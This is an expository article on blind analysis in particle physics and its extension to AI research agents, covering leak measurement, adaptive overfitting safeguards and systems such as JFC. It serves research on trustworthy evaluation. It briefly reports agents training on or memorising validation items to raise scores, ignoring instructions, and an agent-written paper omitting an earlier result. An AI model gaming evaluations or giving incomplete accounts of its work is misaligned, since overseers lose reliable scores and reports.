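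*Measurement of the Solar Neutrino Flux with an Array of Neutron Detectors* (2008) reports that SNO analysts tuned their cuts on one open month of data from the experiment's third phase. The event counts in the rest of the data were altered by including hidden neutrons and removing an unknown fraction of events. Committees reviewed the documentation before the physicists opened the data on 2 May 2008. The physicists then found errors in the inputs to their three fitting programs. Correcting these left the central values unchanged and brought the stated uncertainties into agreement. They also replaced a faulty algorithm for locating the peak of one fitted distribution, and reported both corrections with the result.

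## Testing whether a released number or plot reveals the outcome

SNO's analysts could safely study their altered neutron count because the true count could still have been above or below the prediction. The same reasoning applies to anything else released early, such as a plot, a fitted parameter or the size of a file. A release is safe if it would look the same whatever the outcome, given everything the analyst already knows.

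Ray, in *The MiniBooNE Experiment*, gives a simpler definition of blinding. Analysts may see part of the record for every event, or the full record for a limited number of events, but not the full record for every event. This is a good guide to what to try first, but it doesn't test whether a released number or plot reveals the result. A single number calculated from all the data can be the result itself, and two numbers that are harmless on their own can give the result when combined.

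### Measuring a leak

Almost every release depends slightly on the outcome, so analysts need to know by how much. Suppose a region should contain $b$ background events, with an uncertainty of $\sigma_b$ on that prediction, and would contain another $s$ events if the effect is real. The count itself fluctuates by about $\sqrt{b}$. The leak is the distance between the counts expected with and without the effect, in standard deviations:

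$$d = \frac{s}{\sqrt{b + \sigma_b^2}}$$

A search that expects 50 signal events in total might have two possible control regions. The first should contain 400 ± 20 background events and 2 of the signal events. Its combined uncertainty is the square root of 400 + 20², or 28, so the leak is 2/28, or 0.07. The second should contain 25 ± 2.5 background events and 10 signal events. Its combined uncertainty is 5.6, so the leak is 10/5.6, or 1.8.

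If the effect is equally likely to be present or absent, an analyst who sees the count and picks the better-fitting outcome will be right with a probability of about $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is 51 percent for the first region, which is close to chance, and 82 percent for the second. The first region can therefore be opened, but the second should stay closed or be redrawn.

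The leak is proportional to the signal, so it is worth calculating for the largest plausible effect as well as the expected one. It also depends on how well the analyst can predict the background, so even a control region with very little signal can leak. Suppose 1,000 signal events fall among 100,000 background events. The leak is 0.95 if the analyst predicts the background to 1 percent, and 3.0 if the prediction is good to 0.1 percent. A region that was safe at the start of an analysis can therefore become unsafe when the background estimate improves.

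A plot can leak more than the total count of the events in it. If the bins are independent, the leak of the whole plot is

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{s_i^2}{b_i + \sigma_i^2}}$$

Suppose both signal events in the first control region fall into one bin, where the analyst expects 4 background events. The leak from that bin alone is 1.0, 14 times the leak from the total count.

### A numerical limit at MiniBooNE

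*First Results from MiniBooNE* (Roe, 2007) describes a search for muon neutrinos turning into electron neutrinos, prompted by an earlier experiment, LSND, that had reported a similar change in antineutrinos. The physicists limited the signal in the open data to less than one standard deviation by closing enough of the electron-like events. About 99 percent of the events recorded in time with the beam stayed open.

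In *A Search for Electron Neutrino Appearance at the Δm² ∼1 eV² Scale*, Aguilar-Arevalo, Bazarko and colleagues (2007) expected 163 signal events on a background of 358 if the LSND result was correct. The combined uncertainty on the background was 40 events, so the full result would have separated signal from no signal by 4.1 standard deviations. The limit therefore allowed the open data to provide up to about a quarter of that separation.

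A limit of one standard deviation seems rather loose, since it would let an analyst guess correctly 69 percent of the time. Roe also does not say whether the limit applied to each open sample or to all of them together, which matters a lot when there are many samples.

If a plot would reveal too much of the outcome, analysts can often remove the part that contains the signal. Djurcic, in *Neutrino Oscillation Search at MiniBooNE*, describes a plot of neutral-pion candidates, which the physicists needed because a pion can look like an electron. Purely for blinding, they included only events that had a calculated mass above 50 MeV and looked more like a pion than an electron. Roe shows that the physicists later examined events below 50 MeV that still looked more like pions. Those events resembled signal in one variable but not both, and they agreed with the simulation.

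These restrictions left the physicists with no electron neutrinos from their own beam to test the selection on, so they used neutrinos from a second Fermilab beam. MicroBooNE's physicists later did the same.

### Finding the answer by subtraction

Suppose a data file contains 10,000 events and the analyst can see the 9,600 in the open regions. The closed box must contain the other 400. If the predicted background in the box is 350 ± 15, the combined uncertainty is 24 events, so the analyst has found an excess of 2.1 standard deviations without opening the box.

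The total event count and the count in the open regions together reveal whether there is a signal, because subtracting one from the other removes the fluctuation they share. Neither count is enough alone. The open regions contain no signal, so their count is the same with or without an effect. The total includes the signal, but an extra 50 events are hard to notice in a total that fluctuates by about 100.

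Totals appear in many places that people don't usually think of as results, including file sizes, row numbers, progress messages and tables that list how many events survive each cut. Aguilar-Arevalo and colleagues report in such a table that 2,037 events passed MiniBooNE's particle-identification cuts, of which 380 lay in the main energy range. If the physicists had seen the 2,037 before opening the box, they could have subtracted the 1,657 events outside that range to get the result, 380.

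The simplest remedy is to withhold the total, but rounding it can also work. If the harness gives the size of the 10,000-event file only to the nearest thousand, the box could contain up to 900 events, and the leak falls from 2.1 to about 0.2. STAR's physicists solved a similar problem by discarding a random tenth of their events.

An average can reveal the outcome in the same way. Suppose a research agent can see the results for 900 of 1,000 test questions, and a model answered 70 percent of those correctly. If the agent also learns that the model answered 71 percent of all 1,000 correctly, it can subtract 630 from 710 to find that the model answered 80 of the 100 closed questions correctly.

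### BaBar's hidden decay times

BaBar's physicists wanted to measure a difference between B mesons and their antiparticles. The mesons are produced in pairs, and the physicists recorded the time $t$ between the two decays, which is negative if the meson under study decayed first. The decay of the other meson showed which type they were studying. Leaving out detector effects, the number of decays at each time is proportional to

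$$f_{\pm}(t) = e^{-|t|/\tau}\,\left[1 \pm S\sin(\omega t)\right]$$

with a plus sign for one type and a minus sign for the other. Here $\tau$ is the meson's lifetime, $\omega$ is the frequency at which the mesons change into their antiparticles and back, and $S$ is the asymmetry that BaBar wanted to measure. Other measurements suggested that $S$ was about 0.7, so the physicists had a definite value toward which they could have steered the result.

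The physicists hid the fitted value of $S$ with a secret constant and a secret sign, as in KTeV. But they also had to look at the decay times to check their fit. Plotting the two types separately would have revealed the asymmetry, because the two curves would differ and each would be asymmetric about zero.

Roodman gives the altered time that they plotted instead:

$$t_{\text{hidden}} = \pm 1 \times s_{\text{tag}} \times t + \text{offset}$$

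The factor $s_{\text{tag}}$ is 1 for one type and −1 for the other, so it flips one curve left to right. Since $\sin(-\omega t) = -\sin(\omega t)$, the flipped curve has the same shape as the other for any value of $S$, apart from a small difference caused by the lifetime of charmed particles. The offset hides where zero is, so nobody can tell which way the curves lean, and the overall sign is also secret.

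The physicists also could not draw the fitted curve over the data, because the curve is smooth and would have shown the asymmetry clearly despite the scatter in the data points. They instead plotted the residuals, the differences between the data and the curve. If the fit is good, these should scatter around zero whether $S$ is 0 or 0.7.

Flipping and shifting did not hide the asymmetry perfectly. Klein and Roodman acknowledge that a smooth curve would still be lopsided, and that the limited number of events hides this in practice. This protection presumably weakens as an experiment collects more data, because the analyst can then locate the peak more precisely and work out the offset.

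By its third public result, BaBar had switched to the simpler method of plotting both types together. If there are equal numbers of each, the two sine terms cancel and the sum does not depend on $S$, whatever the total number of events. A merged plot cannot show a fault that affects the two types in opposite ways, but the earlier rounds had convinced the physicists that they did not need separate plots.

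Merging hides the result here because the effect is equal and opposite in the two samples. It would not hide the result of a comparison between two AI training methods. If a research agent knows that the old method scores 60 percent and sees a pooled average of 65 percent, it can work out that the new method scores 70 percent.

### MicroBooNE's blind safe histograms

MicroBooNE's physicists wanted to check their selection by plotting electron candidates from the whole data set before opening it. These plots could have revealed an excess through either a high event count or a change in the shape of a distribution. *Using Deep Learning Techniques to Search for the MiniBooNE Low Energy Excess* explains how they dealt with each possibility.

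To hide the number, they first calculated from simulation how many events the selection should find if there was no excess, and then the 90 percent lower Poisson value, a smaller number that the real count should reach about nine times in ten. The software ran the selection on all the data, kept that many randomly chosen events, and did not report how many it had found. If the expected number was 29, as in the final analysis, the software would keep about 22.

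To hide the shape, the physicists chose in advance a set of variables that an excess would hardly change, and the software made histograms only of those. The set did not include neutrino energy. Suppose 20 percent of the selected events would have low energies without an excess, and 45 percent with one. Among 22 events, the expected number with low energies would be 4.4 without an excess and 9.9 with one. That difference is 2.9 standard deviations, so an energy histogram could reveal the outcome even though the total is fixed.

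The choice of variables matters more than the random removal. Keeping 22 of about 29 events removes only a quarter, so by the square-root rule a result calculated from the kept events would correlate at almost 0.9 with the full result.

The method has two weaknesses. First, the fixed number hides an excess but not a large deficit, because the software cannot keep 22 events if the selection finds only 15. That did not matter in the end, since the final search found 25. Second, releasing the events themselves instead of histograms would let someone calculate each neutrino's energy. For the type of collision that MicroBooNE selected, this requires only the proton's energy and angle, which were both on the list of safe variables. Separate histograms don't show which energy belongs with which angle, but a table with one row per event would. A harness that releases several safe columns of a table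 should therefore check what an agent could calculate from them row by row.

### Fits that include closed data

Any number returned by a fit to all the data can reveal the outcome, even if it describes only the background. In the earlier sideband example, 800 events over 40 GeV gave a rate of 20 per GeV and a prediction of 200 ± 7 in the closed window. Suppose the window also contains 50 signal events, and someone fits a flat background to the full 50 GeV and releases only the rate. The fit gives 21 events per GeV, or 1,050 in all. An analyst who knows about the 800 can subtract them and find 250 in the window, an excess of 3.2 standard deviations.

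A stated uncertainty can also reveal the outcome. An analyst who learns that the statistical uncertainty on a count is 20 events can work out that the count is 400.

MiniBooNE's physicists wanted to check that the events in the closed data looked reasonable, for example in their positions and directions, before they saw the result. Comparing the data with the predicted background alone would have revealed an excess, because an excess would have made the agreement poor. *The Search for νμ → νe Oscillations at MiniBooNE* (Tanaka, 2007) explains that the software instead fitted a signal to the closed data, added it to the predicted background, and compared the sum with the data. The physicists saw only chi-squared, the measure of agreement, and not the fit's parameters. Chi-squared should be acceptable whether the fitted signal is zero or large, so on its own it doesn't reveal the signal's size.

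They planned to release the rest in steps:

| Step | What the physicists could see |
|---|---|
| 1 | Chi-squared for a set of variables, excluding neutrino energy |
| 2 | Plots of those variables, with an undisclosed amount of fitted signal in the prediction |
| 3 | Chi-squared for the fit to neutrino energy |
| 4 | The neutrino energies, the number of events and the fitted signal |

At the first step, the main analysis tested 12 variables. Eleven agreed well, but visible energy, the energy measured from the light in the detector, had a probability of only 1 percent. If the tests had been independent, at least one of the 12 would have come out that low by chance about 11 percent of the time. To investigate, the physicists also released the size of the disagreement in each energy bin, without its sign, and it was largest at the lowest energies.

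They found no specific mistake in the low-energy backgrounds, but these were large and hard to model, and leaving those energies out hardly reduced the sensitivity to the signal. They raised the minimum neutrino energy for the fit from 300 to 475 MeV and started again from the first step. This time everything agreed, and they opened the box on 26 March 2007. Above the new threshold they found 380 events where they expected 358, an excess of 0.55 standard deviations. Between 300 and 475 MeV they found 96 more events than expected, an excess of 3.7 standard deviations.

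If muon neutrinos had turned into electron neutrinos in the way they were testing, the fit would have accounted for the extra events and chi-squared would have been good, so their check would not have revealed the outcome. But the fit could not account for an excess of some other shape, so a poor chi-squared could have revealed one. A release can therefore be called safe only with respect to a stated list of possible outcomes, and it may reveal an unexpected one.

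Hiding the sign of the disagreement probably also concealed less than it seemed to. Tanaka reports that the open sidebands had shown a possible excess at low energies, though it was too small to spoil the agreement there. A physicist who knew this could guess that the disagreement in the box was an excess too.

Information from the closed data prompted the new threshold, so the choice was not strictly blind. It also kept the most surprising events out of the main fit. The physicists had reasonable grounds for the change, and Aguilar-Arevalo and colleagues describe the whole sequence. Before opening the box, the physicists also agreed to report the events down to 300 MeV, so readers could see the low-energy excess that MicroBooNE later investigated.

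### When one group's control region is another's signal region

Several groups often analyse the same data for different purposes. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* points out that one group's control sample is sometimes another's signal sample. It adds that machine learning has made this less of a problem, because a histogram of one group's specialised score is unlikely to mean much to a group looking for something else. A group that has the events themselves, however, can still calculate its own score.

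MiniBooNE's physicists counted muon neutrinos to correct the predicted number of electron neutrinos, so the muon neutrinos were a control sample for that search. But one explanation of LSND's result involves a fourth type of neutrino and requires some muon neutrinos to disappear, so they are the signal for anyone testing that explanation.

How much a released number reveals has to be calculated separately for each outcome. Roe gives the ratio of observed to simulated muon neutrinos as 1.32 ± 0.26, an uncertainty of 20 percent. If 5 percent of the muon neutrinos had disappeared, the ratio would have shifted by only a quarter of a standard deviation. The second group would have learned very little from the ratio, although it might have learned more from the energies of the same events.

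A research agent that tests several hypotheses on one data set is in the position of all these groups at once. Data that the harness opens for one hypothesis may contain the outcome of another, and the agent may still have that data in memory when it starts the next hypothesis.

### Small leaks that add up

If several releases are independent, somebody can combine them by giving the most weight to those that separate the outcomes best. The total leak is then

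$$d_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2}$$

Five independent leaks of 0.5 standard deviations each add in quadrature to 1.1. One such leak would let an analyst guess the outcome correctly 60 percent of the time, and all five together would raise this to 71 percent. Each leak would pass a limit of one standard deviation, but the total would fail it. To keep the total of 25 equal, independent leaks from exceeding that limit, each may be no more than 0.2.

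Releases are often not independent. Five plots of the same events may all show the same fluctuation, in which case they leak little more than one plot does. But correlation can also make the combined leak much larger than the formula gives. In the subtraction example, the total of 10,000 events leaks 0.5 on its own and the open count leaks nothing, so the formula gives 0.5, but the true leak is 2.1.

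The general formula covers both cases:

$$d_{\text{total}}^2 = \Delta^{T} V^{-1} \Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ lists how far the effect would shift each released number, and $V$ is the covariance matrix, which gives each number's uncertainty and how strongly each pair fluctuates together. In the subtraction example, $\Delta$ is 50 for the total and 0 for the open count. Both numbers share the fluctuation of the 9,600 open events, and inverting the matrix removes it, leaving 50 divided by 24, or 2.1.

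It may be impossible to write down the matrix for a mixture of plots, tables and log files. Analysts can then simulate the experiment 1,000 times with the effect and 1,000 times without it, each time produce everything they plan to release, and train a classifier to guess whether the effect was present from each package. They should measure its success on packages not used for training. With 2,000 such packages, the success rate is accurate to about one percentage point, just enough to notice a leak of 0.1. A success rate near 50 percent is reassuring only if the classifier also had everything else the analyst knows, such as earlier releases and published results. The test also assumes that the list of releases is fixed in advance, which is not true of repeated queries to one test set.

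## How repeated feedback from a closed test set adds up

In machine learning, an analyst usually scores a model on a closed test set, changes the model in response, and scores it again. After enough rounds, the model can fit chance features of the test set, even if the analyst has never seen any of its items. This is called adaptive overfitting.

### Guessing without looking

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an extreme case. Suppose a test set has 4,000 yes-or-no questions with random answers, so no method can really do better than 50 percent. An analyst submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. Their scores scatter around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The analyst keeps the 500 or so lists that scored above 50 percent and answers each question by majority vote among them.

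Each of those lists is right on only about 50.6 percent of the questions, but with 500 votes per question the majority is right about 61 percent of the time. On new questions the majority vote would still score 50 percent. Rounding the scores would do little to prevent this, because the analyst only used whether each list scored above 50 percent.

A careful analyst can make the same mistake by accident, because checking every feature on hidden data looks like good practice. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 features and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept a feature only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was not too small in either. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest features into a classifier, which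 scored over 63 percent on the hidden examples, although its true accuracy was 50 percent.

### Counting the possible analyses

The amount of information in the feedback limits how much harm repeated feedback can do. If the agent's random seed and everything it can read apart from the feedback are fixed, its final analysis depends only on the answers it receives. If those answers contain $k$ bits in total, there are at most $2^k$ possible sequences of answers, and so at most $2^k$ possible final analyses.

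For an analysis chosen before anybody consults the test set, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading score. If the score is an average over $n$ independent items, each counting between 0 and 1, then

$$P(|\text{score} - \text{true value}| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The agent could end up with any of the $2^k$ analyses, so the chance that at least one of them has a misleading score is at most $2^k$ times as large. Setting $2^k \times 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the largest error to expect with 95 percent confidence:

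$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln 40}{2n}}$$

| Feedback before the final score | Bits | Largest error, 2,000 items | Largest error, 20,000 items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 20 yes-or-no answers | 20 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Ten scores to three digits | about 100 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

A three-digit score can take about 1,000 values, so it can carry roughly ten bits of information about the closed set. Any other feedback computed from that set adds to the count. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, point out that a language model may have memorised some of the test items during its original training, which would give it information that the count leaves out.

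The bound describes the worst case, in which the agent uses every bit to match chance features of the test set. Even the random guesser gains only 11 points after 1,000 yes-or-no answers on 4,000 items, where the bound allows an error of 30. An agent that used the same answers to choose between a few sensible learning rates would gain far less. A small bound is therefore enough to show that a score is trustworthy, but the agent may not have overfitted even when the bound is large.

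### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for analysts who want numbers back. The analyst can read the training set, but only the software can read the hidden set. For each question, the software does the following:

1. It calculates the model's score on both sets.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 0.04, to which it has added random noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training score.
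4. Otherwise it returns the hidden score with some noise added, takes one unit from a budget, and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

If a model scores 81 percent on the training set and 80 percent on the hidden set, the analyst gets back 81 percent and learns only that the hidden score is close. If the scores are 93 and 80 percent, the analyst might get back 80.7 percent and use up one unit of the budget.

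The noise gives the answers a property called differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect personal records. Changing any one hidden item hardly changes the probability of any answer, so the analyst cannot learn enough about individual items to fit them.

The guarantee covers $m$ questions, each of which may depend on all the earlier answers. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the true value, as long as the analyst has overfitted the training set fewer than $B$ times. The hidden set must have a size of order

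$$n \sim \frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2} \times \min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\ln\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right\}$$

The first factor is roughly the amount of data the analyst would need if all the questions were fixed in advance. Extra questions add little to the data required, since $m$ appears only inside a logarithm. Overfitting adds much more, and for large budgets, quadrupling the budget requires about twice the data.

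The constants that this formula leaves out are very large. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten and answers within 5 points at 95 percent confidence, the theorem requires about 69 million hidden examples. If the analyst had fixed the 1,000 questions in advance, 2,100 examples would be enough. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over tight ones and did not intend them for direct use. In their simulation, Thresholdout still prevented the false 63 percent with only 10,000 hidden examples and looser settings. When they made 20 of the features depend on the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. Thresholdout is probably a useful safeguard, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover test sets of ordinary size.

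### The Generic Holdout

In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) propose releasing even less information. The analyst explores one part of the data freely, then proposes a hypothesis and a test for it. The software runs the test on the hidden part and returns only whether the hypothesis passed. The analyst can keep proposing hypotheses until a small, fixed number of them have passed.

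Suppose the analyst stops at the first yes. Until then every answer has been no, so the analyst could have imagined all those refusals and written out the whole list of hypotheses beforehand. Adapting to the answers has therefore cost nothing. More generally, if the analyst tests up to $s$ hypotheses and stops after $k$ have passed, and each test wrongly passes a false hypothesis with probability at most $p$, then

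$$P(\text{any false hypothesis passes}) \le s^k p$$

If testing 100 hypotheses stops at the first yes, each test needs a $p$ threshold of 0.0005 to keep the overall risk at 5 percent. If it stops at the second yes, the threshold is 0.000005. For many standard tests, the required sample grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$, so the stricter threshold takes about 60 percent more data.

The two methods suit different analysts. Thresholdout allows any number of models that do equally well on both sets, but deducts from a fixed budget for each one that does not. The Generic Holdout allows many failed hypotheses but few successes. An agent that proposes many bad ideas would soon exhaust Thresholdout's budget, while one that expects steady improvement would soon reach the Generic Holdout's limit. The random guesser would reach that limit almost at once, because half of its lists score above 50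 percent. The Generic Holdout also does not show how large an effect is, so Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small hidden set to measure that at the end.

For 1,000 questions and an error of at most 5 points, the different kinds of feedback need test sets of very different sizes:

| Feedback | Hidden items needed |
|---|---:|
| Yes or no, stopping at the first yes | 2,100 |
| Yes or no, stopping after ten yeses | 11,500 |
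| Yes or no, without a limit on yeses | 139,000 |
| Exact scores to three digits | 1.4 million |
| Thresholdout with a budget of ten, using the published constants | 69 million |

Every row except the last comes from counting sequences of answers. At this scale, the counting argument gives a better guarantee for plain scores than the theorem gives for Thresholdout. The two guarantees would be equal at about 70,000 questions.

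Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a related method used in competitions, reports a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by some margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) notes that guaranteeing an error of 0.01 this way takes about a million test items, and shows that the protection fails if a competitor can open a new account for each submission. A harness would have the same weakness if it reset the count for every new agent and the agents could read each other's notes.

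### How much research agents overfit

Evidence from human competitors is mixed. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) cites competitions on the website Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing a test set causes overfitting. But Bertran and colleagues cite a 2019 review of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little overfitting. The review seems the better guide to what usually happens, since individual cases of overfitting attract attention.

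Bertran and colleagues measured the same thing in research agents built on Claude Opus. The agents worked on eight machine-learning tasks and received scores from a validation set. In machine learning, this means data used to choose between models, which is closer to a control region in the physics terms above. The researchers kept another set that the agents could not query. Scores on the two sets stayed close on all eight tasks, over as many as several hundred rounds.

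They then replaced the scores with a single bit, so the agent learned only whether a model had beaten its previous best. They allowed the agent 50 questions and seven improvements. With 5,000 items, the counting bound is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. On the five classification tasks, the actual gaps between the two sets ranged from 0 to 1.9 points. The agents did at least as well on the unseen data as they had with full scores.

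The likely reason is that good strategies are short. When Bertran and colleagues compressed an agent's strategy to 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave it to a fresh agent without validation access, the resulting model came close to the original or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. So the agents were choosing among far fewer analyses than the feedback would have allowed.

By contrast, when the researchers put the validation items in the agents' workspace and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the score on unseen data in 38 of 102 cases, often because the agent had trained on the validation items. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes similar behaviour without that instruction. One of two coding agents memorised the rows that determined its score, and stopped doing so when its instructions disclosed that there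 was also a held-out set.

Some apparent overfitting is caused by bad measurement. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 30 Kaggle competitions. When the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, their average percentile rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With a fixed, hidden validation set, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. If the agents had been overfitting the hidden set, choosing the final model on fresh data should have helped noticeably, but it made little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute most of the earlier problem to lucky data splits and bugs in the agents' scoring code. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) offers the untested hypothesis that the gap grows with the number of different validation methods rather than the number of submissions.

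These results suggest that a harness should first hide the items and do the scoring itself, with noise and budgets considered afterwards. They are less reassuring for small test sets. Suppose an agent picks the highest-scoring of 50 models that each have a true accuracy of 80 percent and make independent errors. On average, the winner's score will be about 1.3 points too high on 5,000 items, but about 6 points too high on 200. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that real overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

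### Knowing the result without overfitting

Noise and budgets keep a score accurate but do not keep it secret. Suppose an experiment compares a new training method with an old one on 2,000 closed questions, and before commitment the harness reports to the agent whether the new method is ahead. That single bit causes almost no overfitting, since it raises the counting bound only from 0.030 to 0.033, but it reveals the outcome to the agent.

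An agent that sees test results while it works can bias the conclusion even if every number it reports is accurate. If the new method is behind the old one, the agent can look for bugs only in the new method's code. Klein and Roodman describe this stopping bias in physicists. The agent can also replace the planned measure of success with one on which the new method leads.

An agent can also overfit without knowing the outcome. If it tunes the new method on the closed questions and never sees the old method's score, it does not know which is ahead. The final comparison will still favour the new method, because only that method has been fitted to the questions.

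Thresholdout cannot hide the direction of a result, because it is designed to return accurate scores. To hide a 3-point difference, the noise would have to be much larger than 3 points, and the agent could average it out by asking repeatedly unless the harness returned the same noisy score each time. The Generic Holdout reveals the direction even more plainly when the hypothesis is that the new method is better, because a yes is then the result itself.

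A harness therefore has to limit separately the number of bits it returns and how well those bits distinguish the possible outcomes, which the leak measure describes. One option is to keep a separate record for each method and tell the agent only whether the latest version of a method beats that method's previous best. The agent can then tune both methods without learning directly which is ahead, and the experiments by Bertran and colleagues suggest that it would lose little performance. This hides the result only if the agent cannot compare the two methods on open data.

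## What agent research systems have released, and what followed

Several groups tried some form of blinding on research agents in 2026. One group told its agents not to look at the closed data. Another ran each agent's finished program on data the agent had never seen. An economist added the test data only after the agents had stopped. None of these arrangements could remove what a language model had learned about the answer during training.

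### JFC and its standing instruction

Moreno and colleagues built their system, Just Furnish Context (JFC), on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person supplies a short description of the measurement and the location of the data. One agent organises the work and hands each stage to a new agent. A panel of other agents reviews the result before the next stage starts. JFC completed five analyses of archived data from ALEPH, an experiment at CERN's former electron–positron collider, and one Higgs analysis of public CMS data. Each analysis took about ten hours.

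The stages follow the order that physicists normally use:

| Stage | Data for the agents | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and event selection | Simulation, and real data outside the signal region | The agents define the signal region, and the background prediction passes closure tests |
| Expected result | Asimov data, with and without a signal | The fit recovers injected signals, and the reviewing agents accept a first draft |
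| Partial opening | A random 10 percent of the signal region | The reviewing agents accept the result, and a human approves the full opening |
| Full opening | All the data | The reviewing agents accept the final result |

Before deciding, the human receives a seven-point checklist. The background prediction must pass in every validation region, the systematic uncertainties must be complete and the fit stable, the expected results must make physical sense, and the fit must recover injected signals. The 10 percent sample must show nothing unexpected, the reviewing agents must have no serious objections left, and the draft must be ready to publish apart from the full result. The human can approve, request changes or stop the analysis. A request for changes sends the agents back to the partial opening. The software chooses the 10 percent sample with a fixed random seed, so the agents see the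 same events each time they repeat this stage.

JFC instructs its agents to "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved." Moreno and colleagues describe no file permissions or separate storage that would enforce this. The agents could probably access the files, since an agent itself runs the fit on the 10 percent sample. The stop before full unblinding is probably also just an instruction, because they describe JFC as largely a set of structured prompts. JFC does restrict what some agents receive, however. One reviewer gets only the physics question and the document under review, so that it judges the work as an outside referee would. The designers could have restricted access to the data in the same way.

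Moreno and colleagues report that their agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context. One agent, for example, kept setting font sizes in plots after being told not to. Font sizes are easy to fix, but once an agent has read the closed data, nobody can make that analysis blind again. JFC reduces the risk by giving each new agent a short, fresh context. Moreno and colleagues report no breach. The group's GitHub account, JFC-MIT, links to a repository for each analysis, so outsiders can search the published code for early use of the signal region, though they might not find a command that an agent ran once and never saved.

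### The Higgs result that moved after opening

A Higgs boson can decay into two tau leptons. JFC's agents selected 27,240 events that looked as if one tau had turned into a muon and the other into hadrons. They then measured the signal strength, which should be 1 if the Standard Model is right. CMS had published 1.01 ± 0.41 for the same kind of event.

The first unblinded fit gave 0.34 ± 1.20. Pairs of top quarks are an important background, and the fit used a 35 percent uncertainty on their number, which Moreno and colleagues call arbitrary. The agents had already measured this background in a control region, using events with a jet from a bottom quark, which top quarks usually produce, but they had not connected that measurement to the fit. The system found the omission on its own and added the control region, which put the background at 0.65 ± 0.08 times the simulated number. A smaller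 background leaves more of the observed events to count as signal, and the result rose to 1.20 ± 1.13.

The correction is sound because it replaces an arbitrary 35 percent uncertainty with a measurement good to 12 percent, taken from data outside the signal region. A second version of the fit, built in CMS's own statistical software, gave the same answer. This confirms the calculation, but it cannot show whether the decision to change the fit was unbiased.

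The problem is that the correction came after the first value was known. That value was only 0.55 standard deviations below 1, so it needed no explanation. Anything between about −1.4 and 3.4 would have agreed with the Standard Model to within two standard deviations. Moreno and colleagues don't report what led the agent back to the fit, but they describe the first value as low and the correction as moving the result onto the Standard Model value. If the first fit had given 1.20 with the same arbitrary uncertainty, the agent would have had less reason to look for a fault, and the omission might have remained.

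Suppose the first fit had contained two mistakes, one lowering the signal strength by 0.86 and the other raising it by 0.86. They cancel, so the fit gives the correct value, 0.34. An analyst who thinks 0.34 is too low looks for a mistake that lowers it, fixes that one, gets 1.20 and stops. The analyst has removed a real mistake, but the published value is now wrong by 0.86. This is the stopping bias that Klein and Roodman describe, and it can occur even when every correction is valid.

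The agents in JFC's analysis made at least one other mistake. Their first test of how well the fit described the data was wrong and made every fit look nearly perfect, with a p-value of about 0.99. The standard test gave 0.065, which is acceptable but marginal.

The agents could have connected the control region before the opening, because everything they needed was already open. The same correction would then have raised no doubts. The checklist's seven points don't include checking that the fit uses every background measurement the agents have made. JFC, as Moreno and colleagues describe it, pauses for a human before the full opening but does not freeze the fit at that point. The agents in one of the ALEPH analyses took a safer approach, keeping the corrections and systematic uncertainties they had fixed before the opening and changing only the input data and the statistical uncertainties.

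Once the result has been opened, the best remedy is to publish both values and explain the change, as Klein and Roodman recommend. Moreno and colleagues do this in their main text. The agents' short paper on the Higgs measurement gives only 1.20, without the first answer of 0.34, and presents the top-quark control region as part of the design.

Opening 10 percent of the data also revealed more about the final result than one might expect from so small a sample. The final result had a statistical uncertainty of 0.23 and a systematic uncertainty of 1.10. With a tenth of the data, the statistical uncertainty rises to 0.73, but the systematic uncertainty stays roughly the same. The early result would therefore have a correlation of about 0.85 with the full result, compared with 0.32 if all the uncertainty were statistical. About two times in three, the final value would fall within 0.7 of the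 early one. So in an analysis limited by systematic uncertainties, the human and the agents can see roughly where the answer will fall from even a small open subsample.

Moreno and colleagues also repeated the Higgs analysis with two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, using the same prompt and data. Fable 5 obtained a slightly negative signal strength, while the other two models obtained values near 1 or somewhat above it. One run per model is weak evidence of which is better. But all three analysed the same collisions, so the differences came from their choices rather than from statistical fluctuations in the data. An agent that saw the result while making such choices could therefore change it substantially.

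### HEP-Ex-Bench and its sealed worlds

In November 2026 the six physicists behind JFC and four colleagues published *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which uses a much stricter arrangement. An agent receives one simulated data set, called the public world, and may examine all of it, including the signal region. The agent has up to 7.5 hours to write a program that performs the complete analysis. The evaluators then freeze the program and run it, without network access, on sealed worlds that the agent has never seen.

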